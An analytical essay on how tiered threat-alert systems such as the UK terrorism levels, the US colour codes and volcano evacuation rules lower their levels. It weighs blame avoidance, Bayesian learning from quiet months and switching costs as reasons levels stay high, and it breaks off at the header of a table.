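# Lowering the alert level: ratcheting and stand-down rules in tiered threat systems

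## What it means to raise a level more readily than to lower it

A tiered alert system sorts a danger into a few declared alert levels, or tiers, and attaches protective measures to each. Governments run such systems for terrorism, epidemics, volcanic eruptions and military readiness, and some AI developers now tie a model's safeguards to levels of capability. A trigger, which can be an event, a finding or a threshold, moves the system up. Moving it back down takes either someone's decision or a stand-down criterion, which is a condition, written in advance, for lowering a level or easing a measure.

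Critics have long suspected that governments raise threat levels more readily than they lower them. When the UK began to publish its terrorism level in August 2006, a reader replying to Bruce Schneier's blog post *Britain Adopts Threat Levels* (2006) on 3 August was quite sure that the level would never fall, because another attack just after a downgrade would be politically damaging. The level fell from Critical to Severe on 13 August, three days after the police broke up a plot against airliners. But that only returned it to where it had stood on the day of the comment, so the broader suspicion is still reasonable. It could mean several quite different things, and anyone who wants to test it must first settle which.

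### The parts of a tiered system

The UK terrorism system, with its five threat levels from Low to Critical, makes a convenient specimen.

Setting a threat level starts with an assessment of how likely harm is. *Threat Levels*, published by MI5, the domestic security service, lists the factors considered: the available intelligence, terrorists' capability and intentions, and how soon they might act. MI5 adds that the intelligence is often fragmentary and will probably always be incomplete.

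The level reduces that judgement to one word, so the danger can change considerably within a tier before the word suddenly changes. A change of level that looks like a reaction to one event may therefore reflect a shift that took many months. On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which sets the national level, raised it from Substantial to Severe after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. According to the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the stabbing was not the only reason, and the threat had been rising for some time.

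A threat level indicates how likely harm is, while a response level indicates which measures are in force. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, police guidance for businesses and public venues, maps the five threat levels onto only three response levels, with Substantial and Severe both mapped to "Heightened". On that mapping, the April 2026 rise from Substantial to Severe did not change the response level, and a fall back to Substantial would not change it either. The measures a given site takes also depend on its own weak points.

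Lastly, the decision to stand down is split among several groups. JTAC's analysts set the threat level, police forces and infrastructure operators choose the protective measures, and ministers provide much of the money. After the Golders Green attack, the government added £25 million to protect Jewish communities, bringing the year's total to £58 million. That funding is not tied to the threat level, so lowering the level would not withdraw it. Those who pay for the guards cannot lower the level, which is up to analysts who do not pay for them.

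### Four ways down

In a discretionary review, reviewers look at the evidence from time to time and decide whether to change the level. The UK works this way. Its levels have no expiry date, and MI5 promises only to review them regularly. Reviewers can consider any kind of evidence, including kinds that nobody foresaw. But if they are unsure, busy, or reluctant to sign their names to a reduction, the level stays up.

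Under the second method, a threshold, the level falls when a chosen measurement drops below a set value. For example, the level might come down in any month with fewer than five credible threat reports. Nobody needs courage to apply this rule, but noise in the counts can make the level change too often. With monthly counts of 6, 4, 4, 6, 4, 4 and 4, the level would fall in the second month, rise in the fourth and fall again in the fifth, and people who have to hire and dismiss guards would soon stop taking it seriously.

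A threshold with a hold period deals with this by requiring the count to stay low for a set time before the level comes down. If the count must stay below five for three consecutive months, the same series produces a single reduction, at the end of the seventh month. The delay is deliberate, and it means the level would stay up for three months even if the danger vanished on the first day. Designers can also set a stricter threshold for lowering the level than for raising it, such as six reports to raise it and fewer than three to lower it. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep the boiler from switching on and off every minute.

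An expiry clause, or sunset, differs from the other rules because it ends the level on a set date unless someone renews it. A review requires the official who wants to lower the level to act and make the case, whereas an expiry clause puts that burden on the official who wants to keep it. The same evidence can therefore lead to different outcomes under the two systems. If renewal takes one signature and no argument, however, an expiry clause is just a discretionary review held on a set date.

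A system can mix these methods, for instance by letting its headline level wait for a review while individual measures expire.

### Three things people call a ratchet

In alert systems, "ratchet" means that levels or measures go up more easily than they come down. The term comes from a wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. People use it for three patterns, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

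**Long spells.** A spell is an unbroken period at one level. A system may rise to its second-highest level in an afternoon, stay there for three years, and then return to where it began. A list of dates is enough to show this pattern, but not whether the danger also lasted three years.

**A rising floor.** The level comes down after each episode but stops a little higher than before. Scholars of government growth use "ratchet" in this sense. The economist Robert Higgs, in a 2011 summary quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), described governments that grow abruptly in an emergency and then shrink, though never quite to the size they would otherwise have had. Lawyers make a similar claim about executive power, which the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule dispute in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They object that its supporters have found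 no mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling, and that slow changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power more plausibly than a string of emergencies does.

Their demand for a mechanism also applies to alert levels, so anyone who claims that there is a ratchet must explain what stops the level from coming back down. Higgs's idea is also hard to borrow because a government can keep growing, while a five-tier scale has a top. The scale's floor can rise at most four times, after which the alert is always at the highest level and people can no longer learn anything from it.

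Security measures can stay in place after the alert level falls. On the evening in August 2006 when the UK went from Critical to Severe, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lowered its own level for flights arriving from Britain from red to orange. The department said in *DHS Adjusts Threat Level from Red to Orange* (2006) that the ban on liquids and gels in hand luggage remained in full effect.

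DHS raised the alert level for mass transit on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings, and lowered it on 12 August. According to the department's chronology of alert levels, it could lower the level because it had worked with transit systems on long-term security measures. So the level came down because the protection was going to stay. A record of alert levels would show this as a relaxation, but a record of bag searches and patrols might show the opposite. For most purposes I would trust the second record, since the measures are what cost money and what might stop a bomb.

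### Why counting moves proves nothing

An obvious test would be to count. If officials raise levels readily and lower them reluctantly, surely the raisings should outnumber the lowerings?

They can't, or not by much. Number the tiers from 1 to *n* and suppose that every move is one step. Each raising adds one to the tier number and each lowering subtracts one, so over any period

raisings − lowerings = final tier − starting tier.

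The right-hand side can never exceed *n* − 1 in magnitude, so on a five-tier scale the two counts differ by at most four, however many moves the record holds. Once the level reaches the top tier, it has to be lowered before it can be raised again. MI5's list of national levels since July 2019, together with the rise of April 2026, contains three raisings and three lowerings. The counts would be much the same even if officials were extremely reluctant to lower the level.

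Counting raisings and lowerings can mislead when a system moves several tiers at once. A system that jumps from tier 2 to tier 5 in one move and then comes down one tier at a time records one raising and three lowerings, and a careless reader would conclude that it is biased towards lowering the level.

Any asymmetry between raising and lowering must lie in something other than the number of moves. The level may lag behind the danger for longer on the way down than on the way up. Officials may also demand more evidence to lower the level, if one intercepted message is enough to raise it but a year of silence is not enough to lower it. Or the asymmetry may lie in how long the level stays up, since a system that rises once and falls once a year has the same counts whether it stays up for three weeks or eleven months.

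Time spent at a high tier is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to misread, because a system that is at a high tier most of the time may face a danger that is high most of the time. To show that a level lagged behind the danger, a critic needs a record of the danger that is independent of the level. In counter-terrorism, much of that record is secret.

### A rule for holding a level

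A standard for how long an alert level should stay raised is also useful. The simplest one compares the burdens and benefits of another month at that level.

Let *p* be the chance of an attack in the coming month, *L* the loss if the attack happens without the extra measures, *r* the share of that loss which the measures avert, and *c* the holding cost, meaning what it costs per month to keep the level and its measures in force. If officials lower the level, they should expect to lose *p* × *L*. If they hold it, they pay *c* and still expect to lose *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, since the measures are imperfect. Holding is the cheaper choice as long as

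*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the higher level costs £10 million a month, an attack would cost £2 billion, and the measures would avert a fifth of that loss. The measures are then worth £400 million against one attack, so the threshold is 10 / 400, or a 2.5% chance of attack a month. At a monthly chance of 4%, keeping the level prevents £16 million in expected losses for £10 million, so it should stay. At 1%, it prevents only £4 million, so the level should fall. A steady 2.5% a month is roughly a one in four chance over a year, which is a lot of danger to accept at the lower level. If the measures avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold doubles to 5%.

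This reasoning also applies outside terrorism. With *r* set to 1, it becomes the standard cost-loss model, which weather forecasters know well and which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same comparison for icy roads, where protective action is worthwhile once the probability of ice reaches the ratio of the action's cost to the loss it prevents. That result assumes a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and nobody can check a terrorism assessment that way.

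In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2011) applied the same arithmetic to security spending. They assumed that the $75 billion a year the US had added since the attacks of September 2001 cut the risk by 45%. The spending would then be justified only if, without it, the US would suffer at least 1,667 attacks a year costing $100 million each. They concluded that it was excessive, though they allow that specific measures may be worth their cost. Their calculation covers national spending as a whole, so it cannot settle whether a particular alert level should have come down in a particular month.

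*p* has to be the chance of an attack *if the level comes down*. A quiet month under heavy guard is weak evidence about that chance, because the guards may be the reason for the quiet. Mueller and Stewart concede that security may be preventing attacks, but reply that US counter-terrorism would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year to be holding back a risk that is unacceptable by the usual conventions. That is a fair reply about the total effort, but it is less help to an official deciding about one railway station.

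*p* and *L* must also describe the same event. The Home Office explains Severe as an attack being "highly likely in the next 6 months". If "highly likely" means a four in five chance, spread evenly over the six months, the monthly chance is above 23%, about nine times the threshold in the example. But the Home Office's definition covers a terrorist attack of any size, including a stabbing, while the £2 billion in the example is for a far larger and rarer attack.

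The rule uses the same threshold for raising and lowering the level. Officials who followed it and knew *p* accurately would raise the level as soon as the monthly chance rose above 2.5% and lower it as soon as the chance fell back below that.

There are three main explanations for why the record might look different. One is that officials avoid blame, because an attack after a reduction could end their careers, while the cost of another month at the higher level falls on other people. Another is that lowering slowly is the right response to uncertainty, since a few quiet months reveal little about *p* and a mistaken reduction may do serious harm. The third is that levels follow the threat and the cost of holding them, without any ratchet, and stay high for long periods when the danger lasts or the measures are cheap.

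These explanations differ on whether the extra months at a raised level are worth the burden on the public, and on what would shorten them. If officials delay because they fear blame, levels should fall sooner when someone else shares the responsibility or when an alert expires automatically. If they delay because they are uncertain about the threat, better evidence should bring levels down sooner, and shielding officials from blame should change little. If levels follow threat and cost, an expensive level should come down quickly even when the official who lowers it has a great deal to lose.

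## The view that officials keep levels high to avoid blame

In January 2011, DHS was about to drop the five-colour terrorism alert scale it had used since 2002. The national level had been yellow, for "significant risk", for four years and had never gone down to blue or green. In *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense*, Schneier (2011) wrote that choosing a more reasonable colour was politically impossible, because people would have blamed the department for not warning them if an attack had happened at blue or green. A high level might frighten some of the public and make others snigger, he argued, but it helped to protect the jobs of those in charge.

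Schneier thought no official would lower the level below yellow, to a colour that told people they were fairly safe. DHS did lower it from orange to yellow several times, once in May 2003 after only ten days. Yellow still warned of a significant risk, so an official who returned to it could point to that warning if a bomb went off. On this reading, fear of blame keeps officials from going below the lowest level that still counts as a warning, but it explains less about how long they keep the level above that point.

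The advisers who reviewed the colour-coded system in 2009 said that lowering the level is hard for an institution, and they proposed removing the levels that DHS never used. Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, reported that they wanted to drop two of the five colours, perhaps including green, and make yellow the normal state. The UK's national level has likewise not gone below Substantial since the government began publishing it. But MI5 lowered a separate level, for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain, to Moderate in 2012 and again in 2018. Moderate means that an attack is possible but not likely, so telling the public that is not always politically impossible.

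The argument draws on the theory that people in office often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because the public reacts more strongly to losses than to gains. The political scientist Christopher Hood made this case in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can avoid blame by making excuses, handing a risky decision to another body, or choosing policies that leave them little to answer for. A high alert level is a policy of the last kind, because officials can point to the warning if an attack comes, and nobody can prove it was wrong if none does.

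Robert Higgs's work supports this view less than it seems to. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he asked why the US government never shrank back to its old size after two world wars and the Depression. Much of his answer is that a crisis changes what the public regards as normal for a government to do, and that new programmes acquire beneficiaries who defend them. Both could happen even if no official feared blame. Applied to alert levels, his explanation predicts that travellers will get used to bag searches and that security firms will lobby for them, so a ratchet of this kind would not show that Schneier was right.

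### The holding rule from the official's side

The holding rule set out earlier compares costs and losses for the whole country. An official who has to sign a reduction faces different ones. Let *h* be what another month at the higher level costs that official personally, in complaints and awkward budget meetings, and let *B* be the blame that would follow an attack after a lowering. Any unit will do, as long as both use the same one. Lowering the level brings an expected loss of *p* × *B* over the month, while holding it costs *h*. The official does better by holding whenever

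*p* × *B* > *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* / *B*.

Suppose *h* is 0.01 and *B* is 10. The official's threshold is then 0.1% a month, compared with 2.5% for the country in the earlier example. A steady chance of 0.1% a month means about one attack in 83 years, so the level would almost never come down in a country with any active terrorists. At a monthly chance of 1%, each month of delay in that example costs the public £6 million more than it saves. The official still keeps the level high, because the expected blame for lowering it is 0.1 and the personal cost of keeping it is 0.01.

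The official's calculation does not include *r*, the share of the loss that the measures avert, because people will blame the official whether or not the measures would have stopped the attack. If the measures did nothing, the country should lower the level at once, but the official would have just as much reason to keep it high.

People also blame officials for attacks that succeed while the alert level is high, so *B* should include only the extra blame for having lowered the level. The argument depends heavily on the size of that extra blame. If it were 0.4 instead of 10, the official's threshold would be 2.5%, the same as the country's, and there would be no conflict of interest.

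The argument so far explains why levels are too high but not why they ratchet, since the official would raise the level at the same 0.1% chance of attack at which they would lower it. A ratchet arises only if lowering the level is riskier for an official's career than failing to raise it. This is plausible, because an official who never raised the level can say that no intelligence pointed to an attack, while one who lowered it has signed a document saying that the danger had receded. If the blame for failing to raise the level is only 2, the official will raise it at 0.5%, lower it at 0.1%, and leave it alone in between, which produces hysteresis that nobody designed.

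### When an attack followed a lowering

If Schneier is right, officials who lower the alert level shortly before an attack can expect serious trouble. The UK has lowered its level shortly before an attack at least three times.

On 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered the national level one step, from Severe General to Substantial, the middle of the seven levels then in use. Six weeks later, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and a bus. The levels were secret at the time, but someone leaked the May assessment to the *New York Times*. Reporters focused on its judgement that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack the UK, and mostly ignored its warning that an attack might well come without notice.

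The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006) gives a full account of the decision. JTAC had raised the level to Severe General in November 2003 because of intelligence about a real plot, which the authorities then disrupted. By November 2004 it knew of no current credible plot, but it kept the level there because several investigations were at an early stage and some of the people involved were probably planning something. It kept the level there again in February 2005. By May, investigators had followed up the worrying leads and discounted them. The head of MI5 told the Committee that officials had also believed, wrongly, that the disruptions of 2004 had reduced the terrorists' capability.

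The Committee concluded that the reduction was "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available, and that even Substantial was perhaps higher than the intelligence warranted. It found that the reduction had changed very little in practice. The separate threat level for land transport, which covered the Underground, was already at Substantial and stayed there. Nobody had told the transport companies that the national level had changed, and the Metropolitan Police said that the change had made no material difference to their deployments. The Committee criticised the system rather than the decision. It questioned the usefulness of threat levels that could change with little or no practical effect, and it wanted assessments to state the limits of the intelligence more formally, so that a lack of known plots would not reassure people too much.

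The lowering drew questions, but the lasting dispute was over MI5's decisions not to pursue two of the bombers before the attacks. MI5 had come across them as contacts of people it was investigating, but had not pursued them because other cases seemed more urgent. The Committee called those decisions understandable. According to RANE's *Tactical Realities in the Counterterrorism War* (2006), some members of Parliament claimed that MI5 had not been fully open with the Committee, and The New York Sun's *Britain Releases Report on London Bombers* describes survivors campaigning for a public inquiry. In its *Review of the Intelligence on the London Terrorist Attacks* (2009), the Committee returned to the matter and examined whether MI5 and the police had missed anything. The Huddersfield Examiner reported that the Committee's members said they could not criticise the decisions made before the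 bombings.

The Committee was hardly hostile, since the Prime Minister appointed its members and it reported to him. Still, most of this blame would have followed the bombings at any alert level, so it doesn't belong in *B*. The extra blame for lowering the level was modest, at least in public.

JTAC had meanwhile raised the level to Critical after the bombings. It lowered the level again on 21 July, according to The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered*, hours before a second group of men tried and failed to bomb London's transport. JTAC restored Critical at once. Its analysts had now lowered the level just before an attack twice in two months. If fear of blame kept levels high, this should have deterred them from lowering it again, yet they later did so a third time. The separate alert states, which govern how transport systems and buildings are guarded, stayed unchanged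 that time after pleas from the Metropolitan Police and the Home Office. If fear of blame played a part in that decision, it kept the guards in place but did not stop JTAC from lowering the threat level.

In the third case, JTAC raised the level to Critical on 23 May 2017, the day after the Manchester Arena bombing, and lowered it to Severe on 27 May. On 3 June, three men killed eight people in a van and knife attack around London Bridge. Sky News asked in a headline whether lowering the level had been a mistake. But it was the last week of a general election campaign, and much of the political argument was about cuts to police numbers and MI5's earlier investigation of one of the attackers. JTAC left the level at Severe until 15 September, when it went back to Critical after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green. This time JTAC lowered it after two days, compared with four in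 May. If analysts had learned to fear lowering the level, they would presumably have waited longer, although the police had arrested a suspect by then.

These reductions did so little damage partly because the lower levels still sounded alarming. Severe meant that an attack was highly likely, so the London Bridge attack hardly contradicted it. Officials can also add a warning of their own. When JTAC lowered the level to Substantial in July 2009, the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, told the public that a "real and serious threat" remained. *Cautious confidence*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, complained that this sent mixed messages. It probably did, but a minister who attaches a warning to a reduction will have less to answer for after an attack, and so has less reason to want the level kept up.

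### Who gains from a warning

Research from the United States bears more on politicians' motives than on analysts'. Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, examined summaries of 373 evening news items about terrorist threats on ABC, CBS and NBC from October 2001 to December 2004. All 23 reports of a raised national or local alert led the broadcast, compared with 13% of the reports of a lowered one. The networks gave an average of 5 minutes and 20 seconds to a rise in the national level and 1 minute and 34 seconds to a fall. When DHS raised the level to orange on 20 May 2003, CBS used 642 words to report it. Ten days later, CBS used 43 words to report the return to yellow, and NBC did not mention it.

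An official who lowers a level can therefore expect very little credit to offset the risk of blame, which fits Hood's theory well. But airtime measures attention, so it can't show what happens to an official when an attack follows.

Other researchers asked whether warnings help a president. *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2004) described a test by Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology. Willer compared the dates of terror warnings reported by *The Washington Post* between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls on George W. Bush. Bush's approval rose by an average of nearly three points after a warning, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. However, Willer counted all reported warnings, not only changes of colour. Nacos and colleagues also found that Bush's approval was higher in months when officials made more statements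 about the threat (a correlation of 0.68), and each additional statement went with about four more points of approval. But both the statements and the ratings were drifting downwards after 2001, and two series that fall together will correlate even if neither affects the other.

The psychology behind this view has some support. Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009) describes two studies in which people exposed to terror threats rated Republican incumbents as stronger leaders than their Democratic challengers.

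Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, reached a different answer with a design that isolates the alerts better. Several alerts occurred while their surveys, mostly in Michigan, were under way, so they could compare people who answered before an alert with people who answered in the six days after it. The share who were somewhat or very concerned about another attack rose by about five points and was back to normal after a week. Approval of Bush did not rise, except in March 2003, when the alert coincided with his ultimatum to Saddam Hussein and the invasion of Iraq. By the spring of 2004, fear was, if anything, hurting his approval. In Michigan, 29% of those who were very concerned about another attack approved of his performance, compared with 59% of those who were not concerned at all. Some of the comparisons rest on few interviews,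 so the study could have missed a small boost.

Even if Willer is right, his result is weak evidence that levels stay up too long. A president who gained three points from each warning would want to issue many of them, and would have to lower the level quickly and often in order to raise it again. Seeking credit should therefore lead to many short spells at a raised level, rather than the few long ones expected from officials who fear blame. Davis and Silver mention the suspicion that alerts exist to absolve the government if an attack occurs, but they could not test it with their surveys. None of these researchers tracked the careers of officials who had lowered a level.

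### Whether independence protects the analysts

The UK cases may count against the blame argument because ministers do not set the level there. JTAC's analysts work in MI5's headquarters, independently of ministers, and voters cannot remove them. After an attack, a minister can say that the experts made the decision. In the United States, politicians were much more involved. CBS reported that Bush approved the move to orange in May 2003, and his Secretary of Homeland Security announced many of the changes. Schneier's argument could therefore hold for the United States but not for the UK.

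A defender of the blame view can reply that handing over a decision only moves the blame. The head of JTAC had to give evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee about the May 2005 reduction. Since 2006 the public has been able to see the date of every reduction, which makes it easier to connect one with an attack. RUSI thought in 2009 that it took "a brave person" to lower the level. It urged analysts not to be deterred by their own memories of 2005 or by politicians who might feel that a lower level was tempting fate. If analysts needed that advice, their independence did not fully protect them from these pressures.

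Fear of blame can cause delay even if no blame follows. Analysts who expect an inquiry may refuse to lower a level until they have a thorough file to show it, and the inquiry will then clear them because they waited. The Committee's mild verdict in 2006 is what one would expect whether the analysts waited for this reason or never considered their careers at all.

JTAC's conduct before the bombings fits both readings. It held the level at Severe General for about six months after noting that it knew of no current plot, which looks like self-protection. But it justified this at the time by saying that unfinished investigations might still uncover a plot, and analysts who did not fear blame could have held the level for the same reason.

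## The view that slow lowering is the right answer to uncertainty

JTAC's long wait in 2004 and 2005 may have been good judgement. The usual defence of such caution is that a missed attack does far more harm than a needless precaution. Woo (2008) makes this case for volcanoes in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*. Evacuating a crowded area is expensive, but the deaths could cost far more if officials order the evacuation late or not at all. David Maxwell, a retired US Army Special Forces colonel, made the point more bluntly in War on the Rocks when he asked a critic of American terror alerts, "Would we prefer no warning and then have an attack?"

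This is a good reason to act on a small chance of disaster, but not to lower a level more slowly than it is raised. Under the holding rule set out earlier, a larger loss lowers the threshold. If an attack would cost £20 billion instead of £2 billion, the threshold falls from 2.5% a month to 0.25%. The level then goes up sooner and stays up longer, but the same threshold still applies to raising and lowering it.

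Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculated when to evacuate the area around Vesuvius. They valued a life at €800,000, which they inferred from what the authorities were offering families to move away permanently. A three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person, or 1% of that value. They estimated that evacuation would save the life of about one resident in ten if the volcano erupted, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of an eruption exceeds 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. This threshold is the same whether the residents are at home or already in a shelter.

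Placing a higher value on life does not change this. For the volcanic field under Auckland, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives a threshold of about 2% for a three-month evacuation if a life is worth NZ$1.8 million, and 0.8% if it is worth NZ$4.46 million. Officials who used the higher value would send people away sooner and keep them away for longer. A critic might call the later return reluctance to stand down, but it follows from the same threshold as the earlier evacuation.

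A defence of slow lowering therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between raising the level and lowering it. One difference is that analysts learn a lot from an attack in one day but only a little from each month of quiet.

### What a quiet month is worth

Suppose analysts are unsure whether they are in a dangerous period, averaging 2 attacks a year, or a calmer one, averaging 0.5. If they think the two equally likely, the odds on the higher rate are 1 to 1. They can then use Bayes' rule to update on new evidence, multiplying those odds by the ratio of the evidence's probability at the higher rate to its probability at the lower rate.

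An attack on any given day is four times as likely if the average rate is 2 attacks a year as it is if the rate is 0.5. One attack therefore multiplies the odds that the higher rate is correct by 4.

A quiet month is only slightly more probable at the lower rate. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a month with none is *e* to the power of minus the monthly rate. That chance is 0.846 at two attacks a year (1/6 a month) and 0.959 at half an attack a year (1/24 a month). A quiet month therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 0.846/0.959, or about 0.88.

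To undo one attack, the quiet months together have to divide the odds by 4. If *a* and *b* are the higher and lower monthly rates, the number of months this takes is

ln(*a* / *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = ln 4 / (1/6 − 1/24) = 1.386 / 0.125 ≈ 11.

So the analysts need about 11 quiet months to return to what they believed on the day before the attack. Bayraktar, Dayanik and Karatzas (2006) use the same updating rule in *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* to detect a sudden change in how often events occur. Each event multiplies the likelihood of the new rate, relative to the old one, by the ratio of the new rate to the old. When the new rate is higher, that relative likelihood shrinks steadily between events.

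This can make a level rise in a day and fall over months even though officials use a single threshold. Suppose an attack costs £250 million, and the higher level halves the damage for £10 million a month. The higher level is then worth its cost when the monthly chance of attack is above 10 / 125, or 8%. Before any attack, the analysts put the chance that they are in a dangerous period at 20%, which makes the chance of an attack in the coming month 6.3%, so the level is low. An attack raises the chance of a dangerous period to 50% and the monthly chance of attack to 9.7%, so the level goes up that day. The analysts would need 11 months of quiet to return to their original belief, but the level can come down after just over five, when the monthly chance of attack falls below 8%.

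A second attack soon after the first would extend the wait to about 16 months, and each further attack would add another 11 months. But one attack does not always justify raising the level. Analysts who had put the odds on the dangerous period at only 1 to 20 would move to 1 to 5 after an attack, which would make the monthly chance of another about 6%, still below the threshold. The economics paper *Breakdowns* (2015) makes a similar point about a risky machine whose quality is unknown. If good machines also fail occasionally, one failure is only weak evidence that the machine is bad, and its user may be right to keep using it.

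The argument applies only when quiet is the main evidence, since other evidence can change the estimated risk much faster. In August 2006 the UK lowered its threat level from Critical three days after police broke up the airliner plot. JTAC could have learned almost nothing from three days of quiet alone. An agency that has arrested the plotters can't justify a long wait by saying that quiet provides evidence slowly, unless it has reason to think that others are still at large.

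### Quiet under guard

The calculation so far assumes that protection reduces the damage from attacks without preventing any. But many measures are meant to prevent attacks, and when they are in place, a quiet period is weaker evidence that the threat is low.

Suppose the higher level stops half the attacks in both the dangerous and the calmer period. Analysts then see 1 attack a year in the dangerous period and 0.25 in the calmer one. An attack that gets through still multiplies the odds by 4, because the ratio of the rates has not changed. But the gap between the rates has halved, so a quiet month now multiplies the odds by 0.94 instead of 0.88. Offsetting the effect of one attack on the odds takes about 22 quiet months instead of 11. In the example with the 8% threshold, the level would stay up for about ten months instead of five.

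More generally, if the measures stop a share *s* of attacks, the wait is the unprotected wait divided by (1 − *s*). If they stop nine attacks in ten, the wait is about 111 months, more than nine years. If they stopped every attack, quiet would be no evidence, and the level would never come down on that basis.

This is the best reason for patience, and also the easiest to abuse. Maxwell complained that people accused the US government of crying wolf simply because no attack had happened, when its warnings might have helped to prevent one. But there would also have been no attack if there had been no plot. An agency that wants to keep its level up can always claim that its measures are highly effective, and the more effective it says they are, the longer it can justify waiting to lower the level. So someone has to estimate *s* from evidence other than the absence of attacks.

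Officials can also recover some of the lost evidence by counting foiled attempts. If the police learn of every attack that the measures stop, attempts still arrive at 2 or 0.5 a year, and the wait returns to 11 months. In practice they will learn of only some, because a guard may turn away a would-be bomber without knowing it, so the wait is between 11 and 22 months.

Another way to learn about the danger is to lower the level in one region or at one type of site. Quiet at places with few guards is better evidence about the danger than quiet at places with many. But if the danger persists, the places with fewer guards will suffer attacks that the guards would have stopped. Lowering the level early is partly an experiment, and whether it is acceptable depends on how bad one failure would be.

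### The cost of changing back

The consequences of acting and of waiting also differ between raising and lowering an alert level. Marzocchi and Woo consider authorities who have already passed the threshold for evacuation but are tempted to wait for the next scientific bulletin, in case the danger has peaked. If the danger is as likely to fall as to rise, they should evacuate at once whenever the delay would leave more than an extra 10% of residents in the area when the volcano erupts. Near Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might be enough to leave that many behind. Officials who wait before sending people home don't face this risk, because the residents have already left.

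Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, compares the decision to let people return with the decision to evacuate them. Keeping people away for one more day means another day of accommodation costs and lost work, but it removes the small chance that a new eruption will start that day when everyone is back home. He thinks a precautionary approach may be suitable if society can bear the burden, but that officials should weigh the risk more closely when the evacuees include farmers whose livelihoods are at stake.

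That comparison leaves out the cost of having to evacuate everyone again. Officials who lower an alert level face similar costs, because they have to end contracts and redeploy guards, and may have to recruit and train guards again a few weeks later. In the earlier example, lowering the level at a 1% monthly chance of attack would save £6 million a month. If lowering the level and raising it again costs £30 million, lowering it is worthwhile only if the lower level is expected to last more than five months (30 / 6). If the chance of having to raise the level again is the same every month, that chance has to be below 20%.

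The economist Avinash Dixit worked out the general form of this argument in 1989. In his model, a firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably. The firm waits to enter until the price is well above break-even, because the price may soon fall back. Once in the market, it stays until the price is well below break-even, because the price may recover and the firm would then have to pay to return. Between those two prices, it stays in or out of the market as before. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) used this to explain why firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit 1991) found that the effect is important even when decisions are only slightly costly to reverse.

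For an alert level, the chance of attack corresponds to the price. Officials should raise the level only when that chance is well above 2.5% and lower it only when it is well below. This is a reason for hysteresis, but it should make officials slow to raise the level as well as to lower it. At a 4% chance of attack, raising the level gains £6 million a month, so raising it too pays only if the higher level is likely to last more than five months.

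The asymmetry arises because lowering the level can save at most its holding cost of £10 million a month, while the benefit of raising it grows with the danger. Even if the danger disappeared completely, it would take three months to recover the £30 million in switching costs. At a 10% monthly chance of attack, the measures prevent £40 million in expected losses for £10 million, which recovers the switching costs in one month. Switching costs therefore hardly delay the response to a sharp rise in danger, but they can delay a reduction by months however far the danger falls.

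Dixit's result does not hold for every kind of uncertainty. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm running a research project whose success it could not predict. She found that the firm should sometimes abandon the project quickly as its prospects worsened, even while it still expected a profit. So uncertainty and switching costs alone do not justify keeping the alert level high. A defender of a high level has to say what those costs are and how the danger is likely to change.

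### How long rational slowness should last

An official who is slow for good reasons should be able to say how long the delay will be. The length depends on the rates analysts are trying to tell apart, the share of attacks the measures stop, and the cost of changing level. Those numbers give a rough date for lowering the level if nothing else happens. If the level is still up well after that date, the delay needs another explanation. Officials may be protecting themselves, new intelligence may have arrived, or the level may cost so little to hold that nobody has a reason to lower it.

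The calculation also predicts that spells should be longer after two attacks than after one, and shorter where the police can see the attempts they foil. An approaching election should make no difference. Neither should who has to sign the reduction, whereas the view that officials avoid blame predicts that this matters a great deal.

The two views are hard to tell apart during the calculated period. JTAC kept the UK at Severe General for 18 months from November 2003. At the example's rates, it takes 11 months to offset one attack without protection and 22 months if the measures stop half of attacks, so 18 months falls between the two. But those rates are invented and JTAC's own estimates are not public, so the comparison shows only that such a spell could be reasonable. Defending a six-year spell without new plots would have required much lower rates or remarkably effective measures.

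An agency could make this test possible by writing down its assumptions when it raises the level, which would also give it grounds for a hold period. If it chooses the assumptions afterwards, it can find a set that justifies almost any delay.

### If nobody knows the rates

A natural objection is that no agency knows that the attack rate is either 2 a year or 0.5, and the wait depends heavily on those figures. The table shows how many quiet months it takes to offset the evidence from one attack under different assumptions about the two rates.

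| Attack rates compared, per year | If the measures stop no attacks | If the measures stop half |
|---|---|---|
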